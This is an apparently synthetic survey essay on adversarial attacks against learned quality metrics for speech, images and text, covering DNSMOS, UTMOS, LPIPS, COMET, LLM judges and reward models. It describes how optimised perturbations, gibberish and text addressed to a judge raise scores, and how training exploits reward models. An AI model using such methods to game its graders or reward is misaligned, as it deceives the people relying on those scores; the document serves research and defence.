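# Adversarial robustness of learned evaluation metrics for speech, images and text

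## What learned metrics are and what it means to attack one

A learned evaluation metric is a model, usually trained on human ratings, that scores the quality of speech, images or text. Engineers use such metrics to compare speech synthesisers, image compressors and translation systems without asking people to rate the outputs every time. The wider term *neural judge* covers any neural network whose score or verdict replaces a human rater's. It includes learned metrics, general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers, and reward models, whose scores are used to train other models.

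A learned metric is adversarially robust if its scores still agree with human judgments on inputs chosen to make it score wrongly. Many metrics are not robust, because small changes to an input can shift the score while the quality people perceive stays the same or gets worse. It is not obvious whether metrics for speech, images and text share one weakness or have several similar ones, and the answer matters to anyone who uses them in place of human raters.

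### From human ratings to a model

The traditional measure of speech quality is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Listeners rate a clip, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and the experimenter averages their ratings. Image researchers do the same with viewers. *DNSMOS* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2020) describes listening tests as the most reliable method in its field but says they do not scale. *UTMOS* (Saeki, Xin and colleagues, 2022) gives their cost in time and money as its motive, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same complaint about asking people to compare chatbots. Reddy and colleagues gathered ratings for about 120,000 clips of about nine seconds each. At five ratings per clip, that would take 1,500 hours of listening. With a learned metric, people do this work once, a network learns to reproduce their ratings, and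 each later score costs almost nothing.

DNSMOS, a Microsoft metric for ranking noise-suppression software, is a simple example of a learned metric. Its developers ran 600 noisy recordings through more than 200 suppression methods and asked listeners to rate the results online. The network receives each clip as a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each of 120 frequency bands at each of 900 moments. A small stack of convolutional layers reduces this grid to one number. Training adjusts the layers until the squared difference between that number and the listeners' average rating stops shrinking. DNSMOS is a *no-reference* metric, meaning it needs only the clip being scored, so it can be used on real recordings, which have no clean original. In *DNSMOS P.835*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021) trained a later version that outputs separate scores for the speech, the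 background noise and the overall sound.

UTMOS predicts listeners' ratings of synthetic voices. Saeki and colleagues took a network that had already learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings and fine-tuned it on 4,974 clips with 39,792 individual ratings. The network scores each short frame of sound and averages the results. An extra training term penalises the network when the difference it predicts between two clips' scores is too far from the difference between their listener scores. The full system combines several such networks with simpler regression models.

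Image researchers often have an original to compare against, since compression and restoration experiments start from one. Metrics that use it are called *full-reference*, and a common one is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) built LPIPS by showing people a small patch of a photograph beside two damaged versions and asking which version was closer to it. They collected about 484,000 answers, each taking about three seconds. LPIPS passes the original and a damaged patch through a network already trained to classify photographs, normalises the activations at several layers, multiplies each channel by a learned weight, squares the differences, averages them over positions and sums over layers. In the standard version, the human answers set only those channel weights,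 1,472 of them for one popular network. MANIQA, which needs no original, takes features from a vision transformer and weights the patches of a picture to reach a final score, according to *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023).

Translation researchers long relied on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) replaced BLEU with a trained network. A multilingual language model turns the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference into three vectors. COMET then compares the translation's vector with each of the other two by taking their element-by-element products and absolute differences. A regression network maps the result to a predicted human score. Rei and colleagues trained one version on about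 12,000 translations in which annotators had marked and graded the errors, and another on how much editing each translation needed.

A language-model judge does not need this fitting step, so no one collects quality ratings for it. Zheng and colleagues wrote instructions asking chatbots such as GPT-4 to grade answers. In *absolute* scoring, the model receives one answer and returns a mark. In *comparative* scoring, it receives two and names the better one or declares a tie. Either prompt can include a correct solution to mark against. Chatbots have usually already been trained on human preferences, which Zheng and colleagues give as a reason to expect their judgments to agree with people's.

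### What validation measures

Researchers accept a new metric when its scores agree with human ratings on items held out of its training. They most commonly measure agreement with the Spearman rank correlation coefficient (SRCC), which ranges from 1 when two orderings match to −1 when one reverses the other, with 0 meaning no relation. DNSMOS's ranking of noise suppressors had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human ratings, compared with 0.82 for PESQ, an older full-reference formula.

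Such figures depend heavily on averaging. Reddy and colleagues compared two rounds of human ratings of the same material and found a correlation above 0.9 when they averaged over groups of clips, but only about 0.5 for individual clips. A human score for a single recording is therefore an unreliable target, and a metric can rank whole systems well but still be unreliable on a single file.

Other fields count how often a metric agrees with people. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Networks trained only to classify photographs agreed with people 67 to 69% of the time, and older formulas about 63%. Rei and colleagues counted the translation pairs that a metric ordered as people did, subtracted those it ordered the other way, and divided by the total. On this measure, their ranking version of COMET scored 0.60 from English to Czech,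 and BLEU scored 0.36. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in more than 80% of comparisons, the same level of agreement as between people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of small language-model judges, also treats human preference as an important reference for validating automatic judges.

All these numbers are averages over a sample of ordinary material, and they can drop even when nobody is trying to mislead the metric. The first-stage DNSMOS model was trained almost entirely on English speech. On a contest set with other languages, emotional speech and singing, its rank correlation fell to 0.65 overall and 0.36 for singing. Retraining on a blend of the human ratings and the model's own predictions brought the overall figure back to 0.90. This was possible because the unfamiliar clips were still the kind of recordings people make, which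 a test set could include.

Testing a metric on ordinary material may not show how it handles inputs chosen to mislead it, because the sample may contain none. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) treat an image of N pixels as a point in a space of N dimensions. Taking one example from each orthant of that space (the counterpart of a quadrant on a flat graph) would require 2 to the power N images, with N in the thousands or millions. A well-known rated collection of the time held 779 distorted pictures made from 29 originals, so a metric can match human ratings on all of them and still be wrong about almost all other images.

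Testing a network on random variations of known examples can miss small changes that make it fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* for an input with a barely perceptible change, found by optimisation, that makes a network misclassify it. Networks still correctly classified 51% of handwritten digits after random noise had made them hard to read, but none after changes about one-sixteenth as large that were computed from the network itself. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the effect to the networks' largely linear behaviour. Robustness testing lagged behind for quality metrics. As late as 2023, Antsiferova and colleagues wrote that existing benchmarks compared image and video metrics by correlation and computing time but not robustness.

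### Three ways off the diagonal

In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) define attacks using a graph with perceived quality on the horizontal axis and predicted score on the vertical axis. A perfect metric would place every item on a rising diagonal, with the score increasing by the same amount as the perceived quality of the speech. An attack is a movement off that diagonal.

A *score-raising attack* raises an item's score without improving its quality. Antsiferova and colleagues concentrate on this aim because such attacks have already occurred in practice. A *score-preserving attack* degrades a good recording or picture while keeping its score high. A *quality-preserving attack* sharply lowers an item's score without any change that people notice. The first two attacks leave an item overrated, which would help someone cheat in a contest. The third leaves a good item underrated, which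 would help someone make a rival's entry lose.

Huang and Toda write the aims as an optimisation. Let f(x) be the perceived quality of a signal x, g(x) the predicted score, and x₀ the original. A score-preserving attack looks for the x that minimises

−|f(x) − f(x₀)| + λ · |g(x) − g(x₀)|

and a quality-preserving attack swaps f and g. The number λ sets the price of breaking the constraint. When it is too high, the signal hardly moves. When it is too low, a score-preserving search just ruins the recording and lets the score fall with it. There is also a practical snag in the formula, since f exists only in listeners' heads and nobody can run a listening test at every step of a search. Huang and Toda substitute the distance between the altered and the original signal, and much turns on how good that substitute is.

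### The attacker's limits and knowledge

Many studies set a hard limit in place of a penalty. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change that an attack may make. For images it commonly caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 8 steps on a scale of 255. For speech, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, compare the loudest point of the added signal δ with the loudest point of the speech x:

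dB = 20 · log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|)

Their limit of −30 dB allows the added signal to peak at about 3% of the speech's amplitude. Text has no comparable scale, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has access to the judge's gradients, which show how much and in which direction a slight change to each pixel or sound sample would move the score. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has access to at most the judge's outputs. The attacker can then probe the judge with repeated queries, or build an attack on a different judge and hope that it also works on the target, which is called *transfer*.

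Most attacks compute a separate change for each input. A *universal perturbation* is a single fixed change that works on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defined it for image classifiers as a pattern that stays within a size limit and changes the label of at least a set share of natural images when added to them. For a metric, the pattern must shift the score instead. Once the pattern is computed, applying it takes one addition per image and no further access to the metric. The pattern can also transfer to models it was not computed on. One that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on a single classifier changed the label of more than half of the test images on each of five others.

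### Why a metric is a different target from a classifier

Szegedy and colleagues could assume that a picture of a dog was still a picture of a dog after a tiny change, so any change in the network's answer was an error. But a tiny change can affect quality. Huang and Toda stress that quality depends on the details that an attack alters, so a trace of noise makes a recording worse even though it leaves the words and the speaker's identity intact. If a metric's score drops after someone adds audible hiss, the drop is correct.

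Every claim of a successful attack therefore needs separate evidence about perceived quality, and the evidence required depends on the aim. A quality-preserving attack succeeds only if people notice no change, and a score-preserving attack only if they report a clear loss of quality. For a score-raising attack, it is enough to show that the item did not improve, though visible damage strengthens the claim. Staying within the budget is not evidence of perceived quality, because the budget limits the size of a signal, not its effect on a listener. A sound at −30 dB may be inaudible under a loud vowel but noticeable in the pause after it.

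Lin and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes an attack makes. They gave 35 people 30 pairs of clips, of which 21 included an attacked version and 9 were identical, and asked only whether the two clips differed. No pair received more than ten "different" answers, and one of the two pairs that received ten was identical. The question was well chosen because detecting a difference is simpler than rating quality, and a change that nobody detects cannot have lowered quality.

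When listeners are too expensive, researchers use older formulas. Antsiferova and colleagues track damage with simple full-reference measures that aren't learned. Huang and Toda use PESQ during the search because another neural predictor might also be fragile, then test selected samples with fourteen listeners.

Success is also harder to define than it is for a classifier, whose label either changes or doesn't. A metric's score moves by degrees, so each study has to decide how large a change counts. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs that meet the study's own criterion, so rates are rarely comparable between studies. A shift of a few tenths of a point in a predicted score is small compared with the variation in human ratings. Reddy and colleagues found many clips on which individual listeners' ratings had a standard deviation of more than one point.

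### Measuring, selecting, rewarding

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. In *passive measurement*, a researcher builds a system without using the metric and then reports the system's score. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), for instance, switches from BLEU to COMET as its main metric in later chapters. The metric's mistakes still distort the result, but the system isn't optimized towards them.

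*Selection* adds some pressure. Contests rank entries by metric, and developers keep the highest-scoring of many candidates. Antsiferova and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing developers used estimated image quality as one feature in ranking search results. Picking the highest score favours both good items and items the metric overrates, and the effect of overrating grows with the number of candidates.

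Huang and Toda list speech systems whose designers use quality predictors as loss functions or training rewards, so that each training step adjusts the generator towards a higher score. An attacker trying to raise a score carries out the same search, but changes pixels instead of the system's parameters. Training can therefore exploit a metric without anyone intending to. *Metric hacking* occurs when optimisation raises the score but neither independent measures nor human raters confirm the gain. Huang and Toda regard the weakness they found in UTMOS as a warning against using it as a target or reward, but not as a reason to stop using it as a passive measure.

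### The maximum differentiation competition

Vision scientists were constructing images to expose flaws in image quality models some years before the work on adversarial examples. Wang and Simoncelli wanted to know which of two models of perception was better without having people rate an impractical number of pictures, so they had a computer find the pictures on which the models disagreed most.

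They tried it on two full-reference formulas. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. The procedure starts from a noisy photograph and follows the gradient of SSIM while holding MSE constant, until it reaches one image with the highest SSIM it can find and another with the lowest. Because these two images have the same MSE, MSE is wrong if people easily see that one is better. The procedure then runs again, holding SSIM constant and varying MSE.

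Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 such pairs twice each, made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. At low noise they were guessing. At medium and high noise they readily told apart the pairs with equal MSE, but they had much more trouble with the pairs with equal SSIM and disagreed among themselves about them. SSIM did better in this test, though the pairs with equal SSIM still showed obvious faults at high noise.

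Wang and Simoncelli cautioned that the competition can falsify a model but cannot prove one correct, and that both competing models may fail. A pair of images that people can tell apart counts against the model however the computer found it, but a pair they cannot tell apart proves little, because the search may have stopped at a local optimum. Likewise, one confirmed failure of a learned metric is informative, while a failed attack may reflect only a weak search. The synthesised images can also look highly unnatural, so a model's defenders can argue that it was never meant for them.

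Ma and colleagues partly met that last objection in *Group MAD Competition*, which compared 16 quality models using pairs chosen from a fixed collection of 94,880 distorted photographs. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applied the idea to image classifiers. Antsiferova and colleagues turned the original method into an attack that maximizes the learned metric's score while holding MSE fixed, so that the measured damage stays constant.

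## Why theory expects small changes to move learned scores

A learned score depends on thousands of input values. An attacker who knows how the score responds to each value can nudge each one in the direction that raises the score, and the small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that dependence on many inputs can be enough to make even a shallow model vulnerable. They studied classifiers, but the argument is simpler for a metric because its output is already a single number.

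### The linear argument

Suppose a metric computes its score as a weighted sum of n input values, such as pixels or spectrogram cells:

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker may change each value by at most e. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, whatever the starting input. This sum is largest when δᵢ is +e wherever the weight is positive and −e wherever it is negative, because every term then adds e·|wᵢ|. The largest possible change is

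e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the signs of δ are random instead, the terms mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is e times the Euclidean norm of w:

e · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Suppose a linear metric has 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and each input moves up or down by e = 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each input adds 0.0001 to the score, for a total of 1.0 point, a quarter of the range of a scale from 1 to 5. If the signs are random, the score typically moves by only about 0.01, because the squared weights sum to 1. When all n weights have the same size, the ratio between the two effects is √n, which is 100 here and would be about 330 for the 108,000 cells of a DNSMOS spectrogram.

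Robustness to noise therefore doesn't show robustness to attack. Random noise would have to land 100 standard deviations from its average to match the aligned change, which will never happen in a test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same difference in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where the penalty for a random perturbation vanishes as the number of inputs grows but the penalty for a worst-case one does not. Training on noise also barely helps against attack. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. After training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

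### Gradient size

Under small changes, real metrics behave approximately like weighted sums, with the gradient in place of w. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for image metrics, the largest score change is approximately e times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Two metrics that agree equally well with human ratings can therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, if one has steeper gradients.

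Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* why neural networks tend to have large gradients. Designers usually choose starting weights that keep the signal's variance steady from layer to layer. For a neuron with n inputs, that means weights of typical size 1/√n, so the sizes of all n weights add up to about √n. They proved that the vulnerability of common image classifiers at the start of training grows with the square root of the number of inputs, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

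*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines through the input space. It found marked non-linearity even close to an input, and more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. This refutes the literal claim that a network is linear around each input, but it is weaker evidence against the predicted size of the effect. A function can bend many times and still climb steadily, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured.

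A gradient describes the slope at one input. The *Lipschitz constant* is the steepest average slope between any two inputs, so the score changes by at most this constant times the distance between them. Certified bounds on a score rely on limits of this kind. Antsiferova and colleagues caution that such theoretical estimates have many limitations, including the number of parameters in the network. A low constant also doesn't by itself make a metric good, because a metric that gave every recording the same score would have a constant of zero.

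### Predictive but fragile features

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to details that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that these details do predict the right answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. A *non-robust*, or fragile, feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

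To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture until a standard network assigned it to another class, then gave it that class as its label. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures from the same original class got the same false label, so learning from the visible content would lead a network to the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the imperceptible alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

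The account extends to a metric if y is the amount by which a rating exceeds the average. For example, a speech metric might be trained on ratings of twenty synthesisers, the worst of which leave a faint spectral trace that listeners cannot hear. Listeners give those synthesisers low ratings for other reasons, but the trace still predicts the ratings. It also predicts ratings of held-out clips from the same synthesisers, so a metric that uses it does better in validation. An attacker could then remove the trace and raise the score without audibly improving the speech. Ilyas and colleagues did not study quality metrics, so this is an extrapolation.

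In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) analyze a regression example with m inputs, each containing a faint copy of the true value plus its own noise. The best predictor gives every input a weight of 1/√m, and its expected squared error is 1/m. With 10,000 inputs, this predictor is the metric from the worked example. Its expected squared error is 0.0001, but an aligned change of 0.01 per input shifts its prediction by a full point. The example somewhat favors the attacker, because the inputs shrink as their number grows while the limit on the attacker's change to each input stays fixed. At 10,000 inputs, a change of 0.01 is as large as the noise already in each one. If the limit applied to the Euclidean size of the whole change instead, adding inputs would not strengthen the attack.

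Errors in the ratings can also make a metric less robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that fit noisy training labels exactly or almost exactly. Such a model can still predict ordinary new inputs as well as theory allows, but it reproduces each label's error at the training point, and an attacker can move an input towards whichever nearby training point has the worst error. Peng and Yang prove that no model of this kind reaches the best possible robustness. More data can make the model even less robust, because more training points then lie within the attacker's reach. Averages of a few listeners' ratings are noisy labels, so the result is relevant to any metric trained until it reproduces them. How strongly it applies is uncertain, because two natural recordings are rarely as close together as an attacked recording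 and its original.

Some attacks do not rely on fragile features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that use these features from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one trained network. They built attacks designed not to work on other networks trained in the same way. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes undid about 86% of these attacks, whereas ordinary attacks still worked about 95% of the time. Bugs were common among the smallest successful changes, but fragile features dominated when larger changes were allowed.

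A third explanation is *superposition*. Networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and activating one partly activates others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed that this overlap is enough to make small artificial networks vulnerable, and that attacks closely followed the directions they had calculated from it. Attacks carried over between networks 5% of the time when the overlaps differed and 98% of the time when they matched. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that superposition is at least one cause. A metric has one output instead of many classes, but concepts overlap in its inner layers in the same way.

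### Selecting for a score selects for its errors

Selecting by score favours overrated items even without an attacker. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes a "regressional" effect, in which a high score partly reflects a favourable error, from an "extremal" one, in which optimisation leads outside the range where the measure and the goal are correlated.

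The damage depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The metric's correlation with quality is then 0.89, and in the highest-scoring items about 80% of the score's excess over the average is quality and 20% is error. Quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case, but the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the items that remain. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, the top scores can consist mostly of error. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which expected quality falls to its minimum as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that, with such errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates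 can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

Which case applies to a learned metric probably depends on the search. A developer who picks among ordinary outputs sees roughly random errors, which the linear argument suggests are modest. A training run that follows the metric's gradient can reach errors that random sampling would never produce. For the milder case, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on how much a judge overrates the best-scoring of K candidates, on average:

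b + √(2v · log K)

Here b is a constant bias for the prompt, and v measures the spread of the errors, which must be thin-tailed. With no bias and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the limit is 0.43 points for 10 candidates and 0.74 for 1,000.

Averaging several judges lowers v only to the extent that their errors differ. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J. Ten judges with independent errors would cut the variance to 10% of its original value, but ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would cut it only to 55%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

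*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves, under smoothness assumptions, that a reward model whose scores change sharply makes extra errors in predicting preferences if the true reward changes only gradually. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are highly oversensitive, even though they are good at telling better answers from worse ones. An optimiser can exploit the resulting meaningless differences in score as readily as real ones.

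### Where the argument weakens for text

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker cannot change a token slightly, so they cannot spread a tiny change over thousands of inputs. Replacing five words in a hundred-word answer changes a few inputs by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged, and readers can see the new words.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that this makes robustness harder to define for text. Developers also check reward models on pairs of answers, so demonstrating a failure requires a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order. In one simulated test, synonym swaps never met their strict criterion for a successful attack, while a language model trained to write whole misleading answers met it on every test prompt.

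The last step of a typical reward model is linear. The model turns the text into a vector, then takes the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector, the reward head. *HARVE* (2026) identified directions in the space of these text vectors that correspond to known ways of gaming the score, and made eight reward models more robust by removing those directions from the reward head. An attacker can reach only the vectors that some sequence of tokens produces, but the number of possible sequences is enormous.

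The gap between random and optimised changes also appears in text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading reward model on random tokens, which scored −3.4 on average. Reference answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5, and gibberish found by optimisation scored 43.8. Discrete inputs seem to make the search harder without removing the weakness. A score-raising attack can also succeed with visible changes, because it only has to raise the score without improving the item.

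Judges that follow instructions have a further weakness. They process their instructions and the item to be graded as one stream of text, so the item can contain a claim about its own quality or a request addressed to the judge. Such text can distort the score through its meaning, much as it might persuade a credulous person, without exploiting a fragile feature. The earlier attacks that Zhang and colleagues review appear to include both kinds. Phrases that mimic social consensus can raise a score, perhaps by persuasion. A single colon can also raise a score, but it asserts nothing, so it looks more like a fragile feature. A metric that only maps sound or pixels to a number is not open to persuasion.

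### A rival view and the predictions of each

The arguments so far suggest a weakness common to all neural judges. A rival view is that susceptibility depends on a judge's training data, architecture and scoring protocol, so similar failures in different media may have separate causes. Some of the theory supports this view. Peng and Yang trace part of the problem to fitting noisy labels too closely, which a developer can avoid. Ribeiro and Schön find that adding inputs can make a linear model either more or less robust. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that radial basis function networks, which are strongly non-linear, were less vulnerable. Antsiferova and colleagues found high resistance in some of the 15 metrics they attacked.

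Whether a metric scores items individually or compares them in pairs could affect how vulnerable it is. With an absolute score, an attacker can gain from any increase along the scale, whereas in a comparison the altered item has to beat a particular rival, and any bias that favours both items equally cancels out. But comparison also introduces a new weakness, because the order of the two items can change the result.

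The two views can both be partly right, with a common weakness explaining why attacks exist and local details explaining how far they go. They lead to different expectations about the evidence:

| | One shared weakness | Several separate weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Nearly every undefended neural judge fails under a strong attack, whatever its architecture | Some undefended judges resist strong attacks, and failures cluster by training data, design or protocol |
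| Size | Shifts far exceed those from random changes of equal size, and grow with the budget, the gradient and the number of inputs | Judges with similar inputs differ widely, and a new protocol changes the shift for the same model |
| Transfer | Attacks carry over between judges trained on similar data, even with different architectures | Attacks carry over patchily, mostly between close relatives |
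| Text | Optimised text beats random text by a wide margin on all kinds of judge | Text that addresses the judge works on instruction-following models but not on trained metrics |

Prevalence is the weakest of these tests, because many metrics could be fragile for unrelated reasons. Transfer is more informative, but metrics for the same medium often start from the same pretrained network or are trained on the same ratings, so an attack may transfer because of what they share. Attacks can't be transferred directly between media, since a change to pixels can't be applied to a sentence. Comparisons across media therefore depend on whether the failures follow the same pattern, especially in how much more optimised changes move scores than random ones do.

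## Attack experiments on speech quality predictors

### Lin and colleagues' attack on DNSMOS

The experiments on speech begin in 2022 with Lin and colleagues, who attacked the later, three-score version of DNSMOS. They picked target values y for the three scores and searched for an added signal δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₁ + c · ‖f(x + δ) − y‖₁

Here x is the recording, f gives the three DNSMOS scores, and F turns a signal into a spectrogram. The first term penalises changes to the spectrogram, the second penalises distance from the target scores, and c sets the balance between them. This white-box attack must also keep the added signal within the −30 dB limit.

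The attack aimed to change any score of 3 or lower to 5 and any higher score to 1. It therefore pushed the scores of clean speech down and those of noisy speech up, and a middling clip with scores of 3.1, 2.8 and 3.2 received targets of 1, 5 and 1. In the example that Lin and colleagues published, the scores fell from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00, the bottom of the scale. The added signal peaked 36 dB below the speech, at about 1.6% of its amplitude, and occurred mostly during the words, where louder sound helps to hide it.

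The decibel measure comes from *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which Carlini and Wagner made a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose. The signals they added averaged −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

### What the listening test could detect

In Lin and colleagues' listening test, 35 people each judged 21 attacked pairs and 9 identical ones, and got between 8 and 17 right. Random guessing would give 15 correct answers on average. Nobody did significantly better than that, so Lin and colleagues concluded that the listeners probably could not hear the attacks.

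Comparing scores with chance can miss listeners who hear many of the attacks. A listener who always answered "identical" would score only 9. One who heard the change in 8 of the attacked pairs, and never imagined one in an identical pair, would score 17, the highest score anyone reached. Exceeding chance at the usual 5% level takes 20 correct answers, so a cautious listener could hear almost half of the attacks and still be classed as guessing.

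The published analysis does not compare how often people answered "different" for attacked pairs and for identical ones. This comparison would be better because it separates what people heard from their reluctance to report it. With 735 answers about attacked pairs and 315 about identical ones, it could have revealed a gap of about six percentage points, if the answers were independent.

The listening conditions were also looser than the standard for faint defects. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) calls for expert listeners who first practise on the defects in question. The listeners switch almost instantly between a known original and two unlabelled versions, one of which is also the original, and judge no more than 10 to 15 trials per session. Lin and colleagues let people replay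 the clips as often as they liked, but report no training.

Even so, the test is good enough to show that DNSMOS's scores were wrong. At least 71% of listeners missed each attack. A change that most people miss, even when asked to listen for it, cannot have cut a recording's quality by three points out of a possible four. The test doesn't show whether a trained listener could hear the attacks, but that would matter more if the scores had moved by only a few tenths of a point.

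### Higher scores for speech that sounds no better

Contest entrants have more reason to raise a score than to lower one. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on the output of their own system, which extracts one speaker's voice from a recorded conversation. The attack raised the overall DNSMOS score from 2.83 to 4.18, although clean studio speech scores only about 3.2. The error rate of an automatic transcript and the score from an earlier version of DNSMOS did not change. Klement and colleagues call the added signal barely perceptible but ran no listening test. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* that the contest's organisers excluded one submission that used changes of this kind.

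Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested their altered clips on listeners. They took the output of seven speech enhancers, which are programs that clean up noisy recordings. Six were finalists in a contest, and the seventh was the contest's baseline. For each of 1,023 clips, they searched for an added signal that raised the average score from four no-reference predictors: DNSMOS, UTMOS, SCOREQ and NISQA, which also rates particular faults such as noisiness and gaps. They penalised departures from the original clip but set no fixed limit on the change, so the search could improve the sound if that raised the scores.

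All four scores rose for all seven systems. At the stronger of two settings, NISQA rose by 1.67 to 2.06 points, DNSMOS by 0.50 to 0.75, UTMOS by 0.47 to 0.69 and SCOREQ by 0.28 to 0.46. PESQ, an older formula, fell slightly. A fifth neural predictor that the search had not used changed by at most 0.03.

Eleven people who work on speech processing then rated ten recordings on a scale from 0 to 100, with the original and altered versions side by side. The altered versions scored between 0.2 and 1.2 points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Finding no difference in a small test proves little, as the earlier experiment on DNSMOS illustrates, so Ochiai and colleagues also calculated how large a change their data could rule out. For the three altered versions, they could rule out changes larger than 1.8, 2.2 and 4.3 points. The same listeners rated two of the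 real enhancers 8.5 points apart, so they could hear differences of a realistic size.

The limit of 4.3 points is for an enhancer whose NISQA score had risen by 1.99, about half the range of the 1-to-5 scale. A real improvement of that size would have been obvious. The calculation accounts for variation between listeners but not between recordings, so strictly it applies only to the ten recordings in the test.

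### Two attack aims on UTMOS

Huang and Toda used UTMOS's gradients to attack it in three spaces, starting from 30 clean clips of read speech, each by a different speaker. In the waveform space, they changed the sound samples directly. In the spectrogram space, they changed a spectrogram that a network called HiFi-GAN then turned into sound. In the codec space, they changed the internal code of EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio into numbers and rebuilds it. HiFi-GAN and EnCodec were both trained to produce natural audio, so changes made through them tend to cause speech-like distortions. Modern speech synthesisers also use both.

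The score-preserving attack worked in all three spaces, lowering PESQ far below its starting value while keeping UTMOS close to its own. In one waveform run, the first step covered the speech with white noise, and both scores collapsed. The search then adjusted the noise until UTMOS was high again, while PESQ remained low. Both scores fell steadily when Huang and Toda added random noise of increasing strength, so UTMOS does normally penalise noise. Only optimised noise received a high UTMOS score, as the linear argument would suggest.

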